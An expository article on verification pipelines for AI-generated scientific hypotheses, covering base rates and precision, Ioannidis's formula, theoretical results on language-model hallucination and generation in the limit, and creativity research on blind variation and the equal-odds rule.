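# Verification pipelines for AI-generated scientific hypotheses

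## What a verification pipeline does, and the arithmetic of rare true claims

A verification pipeline is a sequence of checks that takes in many proposed scientific claims and lets through the few that deserve belief, or at least a harder test. Drug companies have screened compounds this way for decades. Verification has become pressing because AI systems now propose claims in bulk. Language models write proofs and suggest causes for diseases, and specialised models design proteins, drugs and crystals. Cory-Wright argues in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that once machines produce explanations faster than researchers can test them, the bottleneck moves to verification, which remains slow, costly and different from one field to the next.

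The *generator* is the AI system or person that proposes the claims. Each output is a *candidate* until something accepts it, and may be a claim, a proof, a molecule or a design. A *verifier* is anything that accepts or rejects candidates, such as a computer program, an AI model acting as judge, a statistical test, an experiment or a human reader. Most pipelines use several verifiers in sequence. Each verifier is a *stage*, and each stage after the first receives only the candidates that the previous one accepted.

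### How a candidate fails

A candidate can be false, or it can be true but useless because somebody published it decades ago, it answers a question nobody asked, or it is trivial. All of these turned up in one week's run of Aletheia, a mathematics agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran it in December 2025 on 700 problems from the papers of the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia's own verifier, which checks proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, passed 212 responses. Human mathematicians graded those responses and reached a definite verdict on 200.

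Of the 200, 137 had fundamental flaws. Another 50 were technically correct but solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often one with a trivial answer. Of the remaining 13, eight already had a solution in the literature. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from the 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper settles problem 1089. The other five seemed to be new, though the team's experts thought none amounted to a research paper. Searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant took longer than checking the mathematics, and the count of new solutions fell from nine to five during this work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), written in November, gives the count as four.

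Of the 200 candidates, 31.5% were correct, 6.5% were correct and answered the intended question, and 2.5% met both standards and were also new. The designer of a pipeline has to choose a standard, such as one of these, before any error rate means anything, and "true" in the arithmetic below means meeting whatever standard the designer chose. The figures also describe only one system in one month. According to the same notes, on 1 August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems from its model Astra, all ten with certificates from Lean, a program that mechanically checks formal proofs. Ten released successes don't establish a success rate, but they are reason enough not to assume that December's rate of 68.5% flawed answers still holds.

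### From error rates to precision

A verifier's *sensitivity* is the share of true candidates that it accepts, and its *false positive rate* is the share of false candidates that it accepts. The *base rate* is the share of incoming candidates that are true. People who use the pipeline's output want to know its *precision*, the share of accepted candidates that are true.

People often confuse precision with sensitivity. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a prostate cancer test that comes out positive for about 86% of patients who have the disease. That figure is the test's sensitivity, and it does not mean that a patient who tests positive almost certainly has cancer. Sensitivity can be much higher than precision. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues,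 2021) works through data on a related measure in 2,162 men. It flagged 489 of the 499 men with clinically significant cancer, a sensitivity of 98%, but also 1,400 of the 1,663 men without it. Its precision was therefore 26%, barely above the 23% of the whole group who had cancer, so a positive result added very little information. In a population with only 10 cases among 2,162 men, the same test at the same cutoff would have a precision of about 0.5%.

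If 1% of 10,000 candidates are true, there are 100 true candidates and 9,900 false ones. A verifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% accepts 90 of the true candidates and 495 of the false ones. This means 90 of the 585 accepted candidates are true, a precision of about 15%.

The general rule comes from the same counting. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate. A fraction *s* × *b* of all candidates is both true and accepted, and a fraction *f* × (1 − *b*) is false and accepted. Therefore

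precision = *s* × *b* / [*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)]

which is Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In the example it gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 2/13.

Odds make the calculation easier to carry through several stages. Dividing the accepted true fraction by the accepted false one gives

odds after the check = odds before the check × *s* / *f*

The factor *s* / *f*, called the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more often a true candidate passes than a false one. Here it is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The odds that a candidate is true start at 1 to 99, and a pass raises them to 18 to 99, which is the same probability of 2/13.

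If a second stage is equally good and its errors are independent of the first stage's, it multiplies the odds by 18 again. The odds become 36 to 11, a precision of about 77%. Independence is a strong assumption, since correlated checks add much less.

| Point in the pipeline | True candidates | False candidates | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After one stage | 90 | 495 | about 15% |
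| After two stages | 81 | about 25 | about 77% |

The gain has a price, which is that the two stages between them have thrown away 19 of the 100 true claims.

*Estimating the Proportion of True Null Hypotheses for Multiple Comparisons* formally defines the *false discovery rate* as the expected share of false candidates among those accepted, counted as zero when the procedure accepts nothing. After one stage of the example, it is about 85%, while the false positive rate is 5%. Both rates count the false candidates that were accepted, but the false positive rate is a share of all false candidates and the false discovery rate is a share of all accepted candidates. A report that quotes only the 5% will mislead most of its readers.

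Raising the verifier's sensitivity from 90% to 100% lifts precision only from 15% to 17%, whereas cutting its false positive rate from 5% to 1% lifts precision to 48%. A better generator also helps, since raising the base rate to 10% would bring the original verifier's precision to 67%. With a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would stay below 2%.

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) bases its account of generative AI on this dependence. Its example is software that uses a recording of brain activity to reconstruct the picture a person was looking at. Suppose a reconstruction passes if it looks realistic. Modern image generators produce realistic pictures even when the brain signal contributes almost nothing, so in the paper's illustrative figures 95% of genuine reconstructions pass and so do 90% of spurious ones, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.06. If the reconstruction must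 instead pick out the true picture from 100 alternatives, 90% of genuine ones pass and about 1% of spurious ones do, giving a ratio of 90. When 1% of candidates are true, precision stays at about 1% after the realism check but rises to nearly half after the identification check. If false outputs are as likely to convince as true ones, the ratio is 1 and precision equals the base rate, regardless of how many convincing outputs accumulate.

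### Ioannidis's formula

The same calculation lies behind a well-known argument about the scientific literature. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, treats each study as a test that either finds a statistically significant relationship or does not. *R* is the ratio of true to absent relationships among those that a field tests. The chance that a study detects a relationship that exists is its power, 1 − β, and α is the chance that it reports one that does not exist, by convention 0.05. The share of claimed findings that are true is then

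(1 − β)*R* / (*R* − β*R* + α)

Power is the same as sensitivity, α is the false positive rate, and *R* is the base rate expressed as odds, *b* / (1 − *b*). Dividing the top and bottom of the precision formula by 1 − *b* gives this formula. With *R* = 1/99, power of 0.9 and α = 0.05, the result is 15%, as in the running example. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out that the odds that a significant result is true equal *R* times a likelihood ratio, power / α. For a typical study with 80% power and α = 0.05, the ratio is 16, so a significant result is more likely false than true if the prior odds were below 1 to 16.

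Ioannidis's worked example resembles the output of an AI generator quite closely. A team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, and about ten of the links are real. With 60% power, the study finds six of them, along with about 5,000 spurious ones. A significant result therefore raises the probability that a link is real twelvefold, to 0.12%. He then adds bias. If researchers report as positive 10% of the analyses that would otherwise have been negative, the probability drops to 0.044%. Likewise, if the verifier in the running example accepted one in ten of the candidates it would otherwise reject, it would pass about 1,436 false candidates and 91 true ones, and its precision would fall from 15% to 6%.

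Repeating the test can help or hurt, depending on the rule for combining the results. If ten independent teams study the gene variants and one reports a positive result, Ioannidis calculates that the probability the finding is true is only 0.015%, because each additional test is another opportunity for a false positive. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated the probability when several of the ten teams must agree. With 80% power, prior odds of 1 to 10 and at least three significant results, the finding is true 90% of the time. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, that falls to 0.9%. Their calculation assumes that nobody hides negative results. In the pipeline example, running the verifier twice and accepting a candidate that passes either run would lower precision to about 9%, while requiring it to pass both would raise precision to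 77% if the two runs err independently.

The formula in Ioannidis's essay does not establish the claim in its title. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment on the essay, called the proof partly circular because the only kinds of study that came out more likely true than false were those to which Ioannidis had given at least even odds at the start. They also objected that he treated every significant result alike, whether the p-value (the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no effect) was 0.05 or 0.001, and that even his mildest bias term removed most of a study's evidential weight. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the equations accept any threshold, that the probability of a finding being true ranged from 0.1% to 85% in his examples, and that the two sides' methods were "practically identical". That last point seems right, since they disagree about the inputs rather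 than the algebra. Two of the objections also apply to verification pipelines. Reducing a verifier's graded score to pass or fail loses information, and an assumed base rate can determine the result in advance.

The published literature is a poor source for the base rate. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) argues that an AI system trained on papers inherits an inflated estimate of how often hypotheses succeed, because journals favour positive results. It estimates that if papers present about 92% of their hypotheses as successful, that figure is some 56 percentage points above the rate at which the hypotheses hold up. It cites Begley and Ellis (2012), who tried to reproduce 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research and confirmed the findings of only six, or 11%. That 11% is closer to a measure of precision after two stages of checking, and would be too high as a base rate for raw candidates,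 because the 53 claims had already passed the original researchers' tests and peer review.

### What cheap generation changed

One of Ioannidis's corollaries is that findings are less likely to be true where researchers test more relationships and select them less carefully beforehand. Careful selection used to happen without anyone planning it. A hypothesis took days or months of reading and calculation, and a test might take a year, so scientists dropped most bad ideas before writing them down. The mathematician Terence Tao gives an example in OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026). He once spent hours learning that an idea failed at once, and now that an AI model can do that work, he tries "crazier things". The labour of writing also acted as a filter. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that science could treat persuasiveness as evidence only because persuasive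 arguments were hard to produce.

The running example shows roughly how much is lost when these filters are removed. Suppose that scientists' private judgement was about as good as the verifier above. The formal test was then a second stage, and 77% of the claims that passed it were true. If the same test is applied to a generator that writes down everything, only 15% of the claims that pass are true. Getting back to 77% requires someone to build and fund the missing stage.

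How much that costs depends on the field. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where a check often costs almost nothing and each candidate can be checked immediately, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In the example, a laboratory that tested every candidate would run 100 experiments for each true candidate it received. After one stage of cheap screening, it would run 6.5. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them about seven hours a week, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

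## Why a generator of new claims also produces false ones

A generator can produce new claims without producing false ones. For example, a program could start from the axioms of arithmetic, apply the rules of logic in every possible order, and print each line it derives. If the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, every line is true, and the new lines never run out. So the fact that AI generators produce new claims does not by itself explain their error rates.

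A program that lists the theorems that follow from a set of axioms produces only correct statements, but almost none are worth a mathematician's time. It prints endless lines like 17 < 124398, which Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give as an example of a statement that anyone can safely generate even if nobody has written it down before. It also eventually prints every deep theorem, but somebody has to pick those out and may choose wrongly. Most of science has no such program, because no set of axioms determines which compound will bind to a protein.

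So the law needs a qualification. It might hold only for generators whose outputs must be valuable, cover much of what is true, or go beyond what the generator can determine from its information. The formal results address the last two conditions but mostly not value.

### Facts seen once in training

Kalai and Vempala isolate the effect of limited information. They distinguish systematic facts, such as inequalities, from arbitrary ones, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. No rule predicts an arbitrary fact, so a model can only guess at those missing from its training data. They otherwise assume favorable conditions: the training documents contain no errors, each holds at most one fact, and the world does not change.

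The model must also be *calibrated*, meaning that the statements it generates with any given probability turn up in the source of the training data with that same probability on average. Training a model to predict text well pushes it towards calibration.

A calibrated model must assign some probability to facts absent from its training data, and the Good–Turing estimate approximates how much. If a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 30 are of species that appear only once in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 30%. Likewise, the share of training observations whose fact appears only once estimates how much of the truth is missing from that data, and the model assigns about that much probability to unseen statements. Because the model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, nearly all of that probability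 goes to false statements, which researchers call *hallucinations*.

Write *M* for the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of training documents *n*, and suppose that possible falsehoods outnumber facts by at least *r* to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − *q*,

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 3 / (*q* × *r*) − √(6 ln(6/*q*) / *n*)

Miscalibration measures how far the model departs from the definition above, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms allow for lucky guesses and sampling error.

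Suppose a model trains on a million documents about lunches, 300,000 of which report a fact that appears nowhere else, so *M* is 0.30. Suppose also that falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one and that *q* is 0.01. The lucky-guess term is then 0.0003 and the sampling term about 0.006, so a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates at least 29% of the time when it generates statements about lunches. This floor drops to 24% if miscalibration is 0.05 and disappears if it is 0.30.

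The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and Vempala describe a crude algorithm that usually repeats training facts but, with probability *M*, picks an unseen statement at random. It is almost calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds *M*. They also caution that their result does not prove hallucination is inevitable. Training after the prediction stage can improve accuracy while making the model less calibrated, and there is no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the titles of published articles.

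Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple language models trained on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which may be why the hallucination rate did not rise as much as the share of once-seen facts. They then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. Hallucination fell by up to 40% without a loss of accuracy, which suggests that miscalibration can reduce hallucination in practice, as the formula allows.

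A miscalibrated model can make fewer errors by repeating what it has seen, but its new claims are no more likely to be true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, do not assume calibration and ask only whether the model ever outputs something outside its training data. Suppose at most 1,000 statements are true, a million remain unseen, and each unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Any particular unseen statement then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. A model that spreads its guesses across many of them will produce mostly false ones, and a model that always makes the same guess will almost certainly be wrong. The paper's bound implies a 95% probability that at least 98% of the model's novel output is false, however it was trained.

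### Guesses better than chance

The weak point in both arguments, as accounts of science, is that they assume all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A chemist who has studied a thousand compounds can say which untried ones look promising. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that discovery is essentially impossible under the original assumptions. They add a *frontier* of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. Beyond the frontier, nearly all unseen statements are still false.

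The expected ratio of discoveries to errors on the frontier is *b* / (1 − *b*), where *b* is the average probability that a frontier statement is true, weighted by how often the model outputs each statement. This is the base rate from the previous section, written as odds. If *b* is 50%, the model is expected to make one error per discovery, and if *b* is 10%, nine. A developer can improve the ratio by steering the model towards safer statements, but those are closer to what the data already imply. The most defensible version of the premise is therefore that a generator will sometimes be wrong when it makes claims that the evidence doesn't settle.

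Many once-seen facts are a sign that the training data have not exhausted the field, which leaves room for both new truths and new errors. Uzunoglu and colleagues prove that the expected share of outputs that are discoveries is at most the sum of *M*, the miscalibration and a small sampling term, multiplied by the highest probability that any frontier statement is true. If *M* is 0.30, calibration is perfect and no frontier statement is more than 50% likely to be true, discoveries make up at most about 15% of the output.

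To test this, they fine-tuned two open-weight language models on sets of materials, varying the share of chemical systems (combinations of elements) that appeared only once. The models then had to propose formulas that entered a public database after their training data ended. Models trained on a larger share of once-seen systems recovered more of these formulas, and the same pattern held for edits to DNA sequences. On unseen materials from the same database snapshot as the training data, one of the models also made more errors as its discoveries rose. Only an exact match with the recorded formula counted, so a different material with the right properties would have been scored as a failure. The probabilities on the frontier are also hard to estimate, so nobody yet knows how discoveries trade off against errors in a given field.

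### From generating to classifying

Arbitrary facts are only one source of error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) address the others with a reduction, proving that generating valid statements is at least as hard as classifying statements as valid or not.

Divide all plausible strings of text into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Build a test in which half the examples are valid strings, drawn as in the training data, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from *E*. Any language model can take this test. Count a string as "valid" if the model generates it with probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and as "invalid" otherwise. Then

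err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of the "Is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong when used as a classifier. The ratio |*V*| / |*E*| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid strings. The last term, δ, measures calibration at a single threshold. For the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, δ is the difference between how often the model generates a string from that set and how often the training distribution does.

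The inequality comes from adding the classifier's two kinds of mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid strings. The model generates any error the classifier accepts with probability above 1/|*E*|. The classifier rejects valid strings that the model rates below this threshold. If the training distribution often produces strings below the threshold, a calibrated model must generate such strings about as often. Valid strings can account for at most |*V*| / |*E*| of that probability, so the rest must be on errors.

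The inequality extends to models that answer prompts, where the ratio is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A question about somebody's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the model misclassifies 20% of the test and δ is 0.02, at least 37% of its answers are wrong. The classifier may fail because the facts are arbitrary, the model is a poor fit for the task, the problem is computationally hard, or the question differs from those in training. Any of these problems can also affect a hypothesis generator.

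A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that looks up questions in a fixed database, does sums on a calculator, and otherwise declines. These models are consistent with the inequality because their δ is large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are unavoidable only for base models, which have had no training beyond prediction. They argue that errors persist after later training largely because of how answers are scored. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns none, guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining. They propose deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer (nine points at *t* = 0.9), which makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds *t*.

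A hypothesis generator's confidence threshold, *t*, sets the base rate of true hypotheses among its candidates. If the model's confidence is accurate, each candidate it proposes has a probability above *t* of being true. A high threshold also excludes long shots. If the best available idea about a disease has a 5% chance of being right, a generator with *t* at 0.5 will never propose it, even though a laboratory might gladly test twenty such ideas to find one that works.

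### Generation in the limit

Another line of theory uses no probabilities and concerns what a generator can achieve with unlimited examples and computing power. Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced it in 2024 as a game between a generator and an adversary. In this theory, a *language* is any infinite set of strings, which can represent the valid claims in some field.

1. Both players know an infinite list of candidate languages.
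2. The adversary secretly picks one of them, *K*, as the target.
3. In each round the adversary reveals a string from *K*, in any order it likes, as long as every string in *K* appears eventually.
4. The generator answers with a string that the adversary has not yet shown. Nobody tells it whether the answer belongs to *K*.
5. The generator wins if, after some finite number of rounds, all its answers belong to *K*.

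*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) illustrates the game with integers. One candidate language contains every integer, and each of the others contains all the integers from some starting point upwards. If the adversary reveals 3, every larger integer must also belong to *K*, so the generator can answer with larger numbers forever and never make a mistake. It can do this without knowing whether *K* starts at 3, starts at −1,000 or has no starting point.

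Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a generator can win for any list of languages. This was surprising because work since the 1960s had shown that *identifying* the target is impossible for most interesting lists. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, describe how the winning algorithm works. It keeps a chain of candidate languages that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and answers from a language far down the chain. It moves further down as the rounds pass and eventually passes *K*. From then on, every language it uses lies inside *K*, so every answer is valid.

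This is another counterexample to the unqualified premise that a generator of new claims also produces false ones. It is more interesting than the theorem-printing program because this generator learns from examples alone. Staying valid limits its output too. The algorithm can never determine when it has passed *K*, so it has to keep moving to smaller languages, and its answers may end up covering a vanishing fraction of the target.

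### Validity against breadth

Kalavasis and colleagues study how much breadth a valid generator must give up. Their generator outputs a set of strings at each step, and they ask when it can eventually produce everything in *K* that the adversary has not shown. They prove that this is possible exactly when the generator could also identify *K*, which rules out most lists of interest. Letting it miss finitely many strings makes the task slightly easier, but the task is still impossible for the regular languages, which are simple patterns that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. If the generator's output must also eventually stop changing, missing finitely many strings is no easier than missing none.

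Producing every string in *K* is a severe demand, though. Kleinberg and Wei instead measure breadth by *density*. They list the strings of *K* in a fixed order and measure what fraction of the first *N* the generator ever outputs, as *N* grows. Their algorithm makes only finitely many errors and always keeps this fraction above a fixed positive constant, so the collapse in the original algorithm was avoidable. Later work raised the constant to one half, and no algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal about half of the strings before the generator outputs them.

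A generator can cover its target well overall and still leave gaps. In *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Wei require the generator to cover a fair share of every sufficiently large region of the target, which might be thought of as a topic or style. Some lists of languages force this share to zero. When the strings vary along two or more dimensions, a generator that does as well as possible for one target may have to do worse for another, so its designer has to decide which possible targets matter most.

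Most of these results require that errors eventually stop, a standard that no working generator of hypotheses meets. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow errors to continue forever at a limited rate. This helps only with collections of languages too large to write as a list, since for any list a generator can eventually stop making errors. For some of these larger collections, no generator can stop making errors, but one can make them so rare that their share of all rounds tends to zero. For any error rate above zero, there is a collection on which a generator can achieve that rate but no lower one. There is also a collection for which the adversary can prevent any given generator from ever producing a correct string.

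Allowing a generator to make errors sometimes lets it achieve breadth. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) studies generators that must produce the most important strings promptly, and finds strong impossibility results for generators without errors, while sparse errors make timely breadth achievable. But Panigrahi and colleagues exhibit a collection for which a generator can be valid but its density stays at zero no matter how many errors it may make, because allowing errors does not give it the information it lacks.

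How much accuracy a generator must give up for breadth also depends on what counts as new. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) recasts the game in terms of precision and *recall*, the share of the target that the generator covers. It allows the generator to keep making errors forever, as long as they become ever rarer. A generator that errs only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes ten errors in its first 1,024 outputs and 19 in its first million, so its precision approaches 100%.

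Allowing ever-rarer errors helps most when the adversary permanently hides much of the target. If it reveals 2% of the strings, the best known guarantee for a generator whose errors must stop is a recall of 1%. With ever-rarer errors, the guaranteed recall approaches 100% as the revealed share shrinks towards zero, because the generator can mix safe answers with occasional exploratory ones. Strauss and colleagues also relax the rule that every output must be new. If a fixed share of outputs, however small, may repeat known strings, precision and recall can both reach 100%. Part of the apparent conflict between breadth and accuracy therefore arises because the generator gets no credit for strings that have already been revealed.

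These theorems describe an infinite game, so a laboratory cannot use them to predict next month's error rate. "After some finite number of rounds" might mean ten rounds or too many to ever complete. Panigrahi and colleagues do identify a problem that also affects real counts. A generator that repeats its correct outputs can have a low error rate per attempt even when most of its *distinct* outputs are wrong.

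### Adding a checker

Nearly all of this theory concerns generators that learn from examples and receive no feedback on whether a particular output is right. A verification pipeline is meant to provide that feedback. Kalai and Vempala note that there is no statistical reason for errors that a model could catch by checking a source document, since a filter can remove them. Das and Srivastava suggest that novelty leads to hallucination when there is no feedback, and that feedback may reduce hallucination while the generator continues to produce novel outputs.

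In principle, a perfect checker would remove the conflict between validity and breadth. A generator could submit every possible string to the checker, in order of length, and publish those that pass. It would never publish an error and would eventually reach every valid claim. The theorem-printing program works on the same principle, except that its rules of inference cannot produce false lines. In practice, proof assistants come closest to such a checker, but even a perfect check of whether a claim is true would not establish whether it is worth having.

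A more adventurous generator has more of its candidates rejected. There are about 10^143 strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space, too many for anyone to check. A trained generator is useful because it raises the base rate enough to make checking practical. At a base rate of *b*, a perfect checker examines 1/*b* candidates on average for each one it accepts, which is two at 50%, compared with 100 in the earlier example. The more adventurous generator may well be the better choice if a check costs a fraction of a penny, but it probably isn't if each check takes a month of laboratory work.

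When the verifier is imperfect, a more adventurous generator increases both the work of checking and the share of accepted claims that are false. The verifier in the previous section had a precision of only 15% when 1% of the generated claims were true, but it would reach 95% with a more cautious generator that was right half the time.

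## How much error comes with novelty: research on creativity

The first choice in building a pipeline is how far the generator should go beyond its evidence. The theory in the previous section implies that a generator that does this will sometimes be wrong, but it doesn't predict how many extra errors come with each discovery. Research on human creativity might provide an estimate, since most of the ideas people propose also fail.

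### Blind variation and selective retention

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that people think creatively by producing ideas without knowing which will work, then testing them and keeping the ones that do. He called this *blind variation and selective retention*. Simonton points out in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013) that Campbell used "blind" to mean both that ideas do not depend on the circumstances in which they arise and that a correct idea is equally likely at any point in a series of attempts. A blind search need not be random. Someone who checks every square of a grid in order is searching blindly if they don't know which square holds the answer.

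Campbell never defined creativity and only loosely defined blindness. Dean Keith Simonton, the psychologist who has defended the theory most persistently, tried to repair this. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, gives each idea three numbers between 0 and 1, all from the point of view of the person who has it:

- *p*, the initial probability, is how readily the idea comes to mind.
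- *u*, the utility, is how useful the idea finally proves to be.
- *v*, the prior knowledge, is how well the person knew that utility before testing the idea.

The idea's creativity is then

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

The first factor is originality and the last is surprise. Because the formula multiplies them, an idea that is obvious, useless or already familiar scores zero. Simonton's example is an unusual idea (*p* = 0.1) that works well (*u* = 0.9) and that its creator had an informed hunch about (*v* = 0.5). Its score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41. Changing only the prior knowledge changes the score a great deal:

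| What the creator knew beforehand | *v* | *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about whether it would work | 0 | 0.81 |
| An informed hunch | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Almost certain of its value | 0.9 | 0.08 |

The idea is equally original and equally useful in all three rows. Neither of the other factors can exceed 1, so *c* cannot exceed 1 − *v*. Only ideas whose value nobody could have foreseen can therefore get the highest scores.

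The converse is false, because most ideas of unknown value are bad. If the three numbers are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average score is 0.125 and only about 3% of ideas score above 0.5. Simonton simulated 10,000 ideas and found the same lopsided pattern. Ideas that came readily to mind and were already known to work all had low creativity. The rest ranged from worthless to brilliant, and the creator cannot tell which are which without testing them.

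### What the formula leaves out

One objection is that all this is true by definition. Simonton replied in 2013 that the definitions at least imply something interesting, that lopsided pattern. But a pattern that follows from the definitions isn't evidence about how people think. He now gives a better answer, which is that the theory would fail as an account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try. He proposes testing this on a large sample of well-documented creative episodes, and concedes that single cases, such as Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*, can only illustrate the theory.

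Other critics argue that expertise guides creative people, so their ideas are not blind. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner has argued that variation is either blind or not, with no degrees. Simonton accepts the role of expertise but thinks blindness comes in degrees. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four possible arrangements had to be right, so *v* was about a quarter for each. A palaeontologist digging at a new site has no such guarantee, because the site may contain no fossils. Watson could have narrowed his search much further with Chargaff's rules, which describe the proportions of the bases in DNA. Builders can likewise help a generator by giving it every known constraint before asking it to guess.

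The formula also contains no base rate. It scores an idea that works but doesn't give the number of ideas that fail for each one that does. The usual figures are recollections, not counts. Simonton quotes the physicist Michael Faraday, who thought that even the most successful investigators saw less than a tenth of their suggestions and hopes realised. Simonton takes this to mean about ten experiments per creative idea. The economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that a great discoverer's wrong guesses must far outnumber the right ones, and that no record survives of more than a hundredth of them.

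### The equal-odds rule

Simonton's *equal-odds rule* was an attempt to say something about the rate. It holds that every work a person produces has, on average, the same chance of being a success, so the number of hits is roughly proportional to total output. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write it as

*H* = *ρT* + *e*

where *H* is the number of hits, *T* is the total number of works, *ρ* is the hit ratio and *e* is an error term that allows for luck and for differences between people. The rule makes two testable predictions. The hit ratio *H* / *T* should be unrelated to *T*, and prolific people should differ more from one another in their number of hits than unproductive people do.

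Forthmann and Dumas tested it on 50 eminent American neurosurgeons. The number of papers a surgeon wrote as first author correlated at 0.61 with total citations and at 0.86 with the number of papers cited at least once. A straight line through zero predicted the data better than an unrestricted one, and the spread widened with output, as predicted. The evidence is rather weak because every surgeon in the sample was already eminent and a paper needed only one citation to count as a hit.

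Larger studies have compared scientists with themselves over time. Michalska-Smith and Allesina (2017), in *And, not or*, used nearly 200,000 papers to compare the more and less productive years of each of more than 1,600 members of the US National Academy of Sciences. In more productive years, a scientist's most cited paper tended to have more citations, the least cited paper had fewer, and the average was about the same. Shuffling each scientist's citation counts among their papers produced almost exactly the same pattern, because the highest count tends to be higher and the lowest count lower when more papers are drawn from the same distribution. The real data still differed slightly from the shuffled data, which suggests that quality suffers slightly in busy years.

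Sinatra, Wang and colleagues found in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016) that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Most scientists publish it early or in mid-career, but year-to-year changes in how many papers they write fully explain this. The physicist Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and the chemist John Fenn won one for work he did after Yale forced him to retire. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports the same random timing in artistic careers.

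The timing of a researcher's best work is not always random. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) finds that Nobel laureates' prize-winning papers tend to come early in their careers, although the best of their other papers fall at random. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) finds that the timing was not random among academics in the 11 years around their tenure decision, though it was in every comparison group. Incentives can evidently affect when people do their best work.

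### Where the rule fails

Scientists can have different hit ratios even if their hits are randomly timed within their careers. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which the impact of every scientist's papers is drawn from the same distribution, and scientists differ only in how many papers they write. It failed to reproduce how the impact of a scientist's best paper rises with output. Their better model multiplies the luck of each project by a factor *Q*, which differs between scientists but stays constant through a career. On a logarithmic scale, luck varies about four times as much as *Q*, so a hit depends mostly on luck, but some scientists reliably get more out of a project than others.

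In *Strict Equal Odds*, Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues distinguish two versions of the equal odds rule and provide a statistical test for telling them apart. The ordinary version allows hit ratios to differ between people, provided the ratios are unrelated to output, while the strict version requires the same ratio for everyone.

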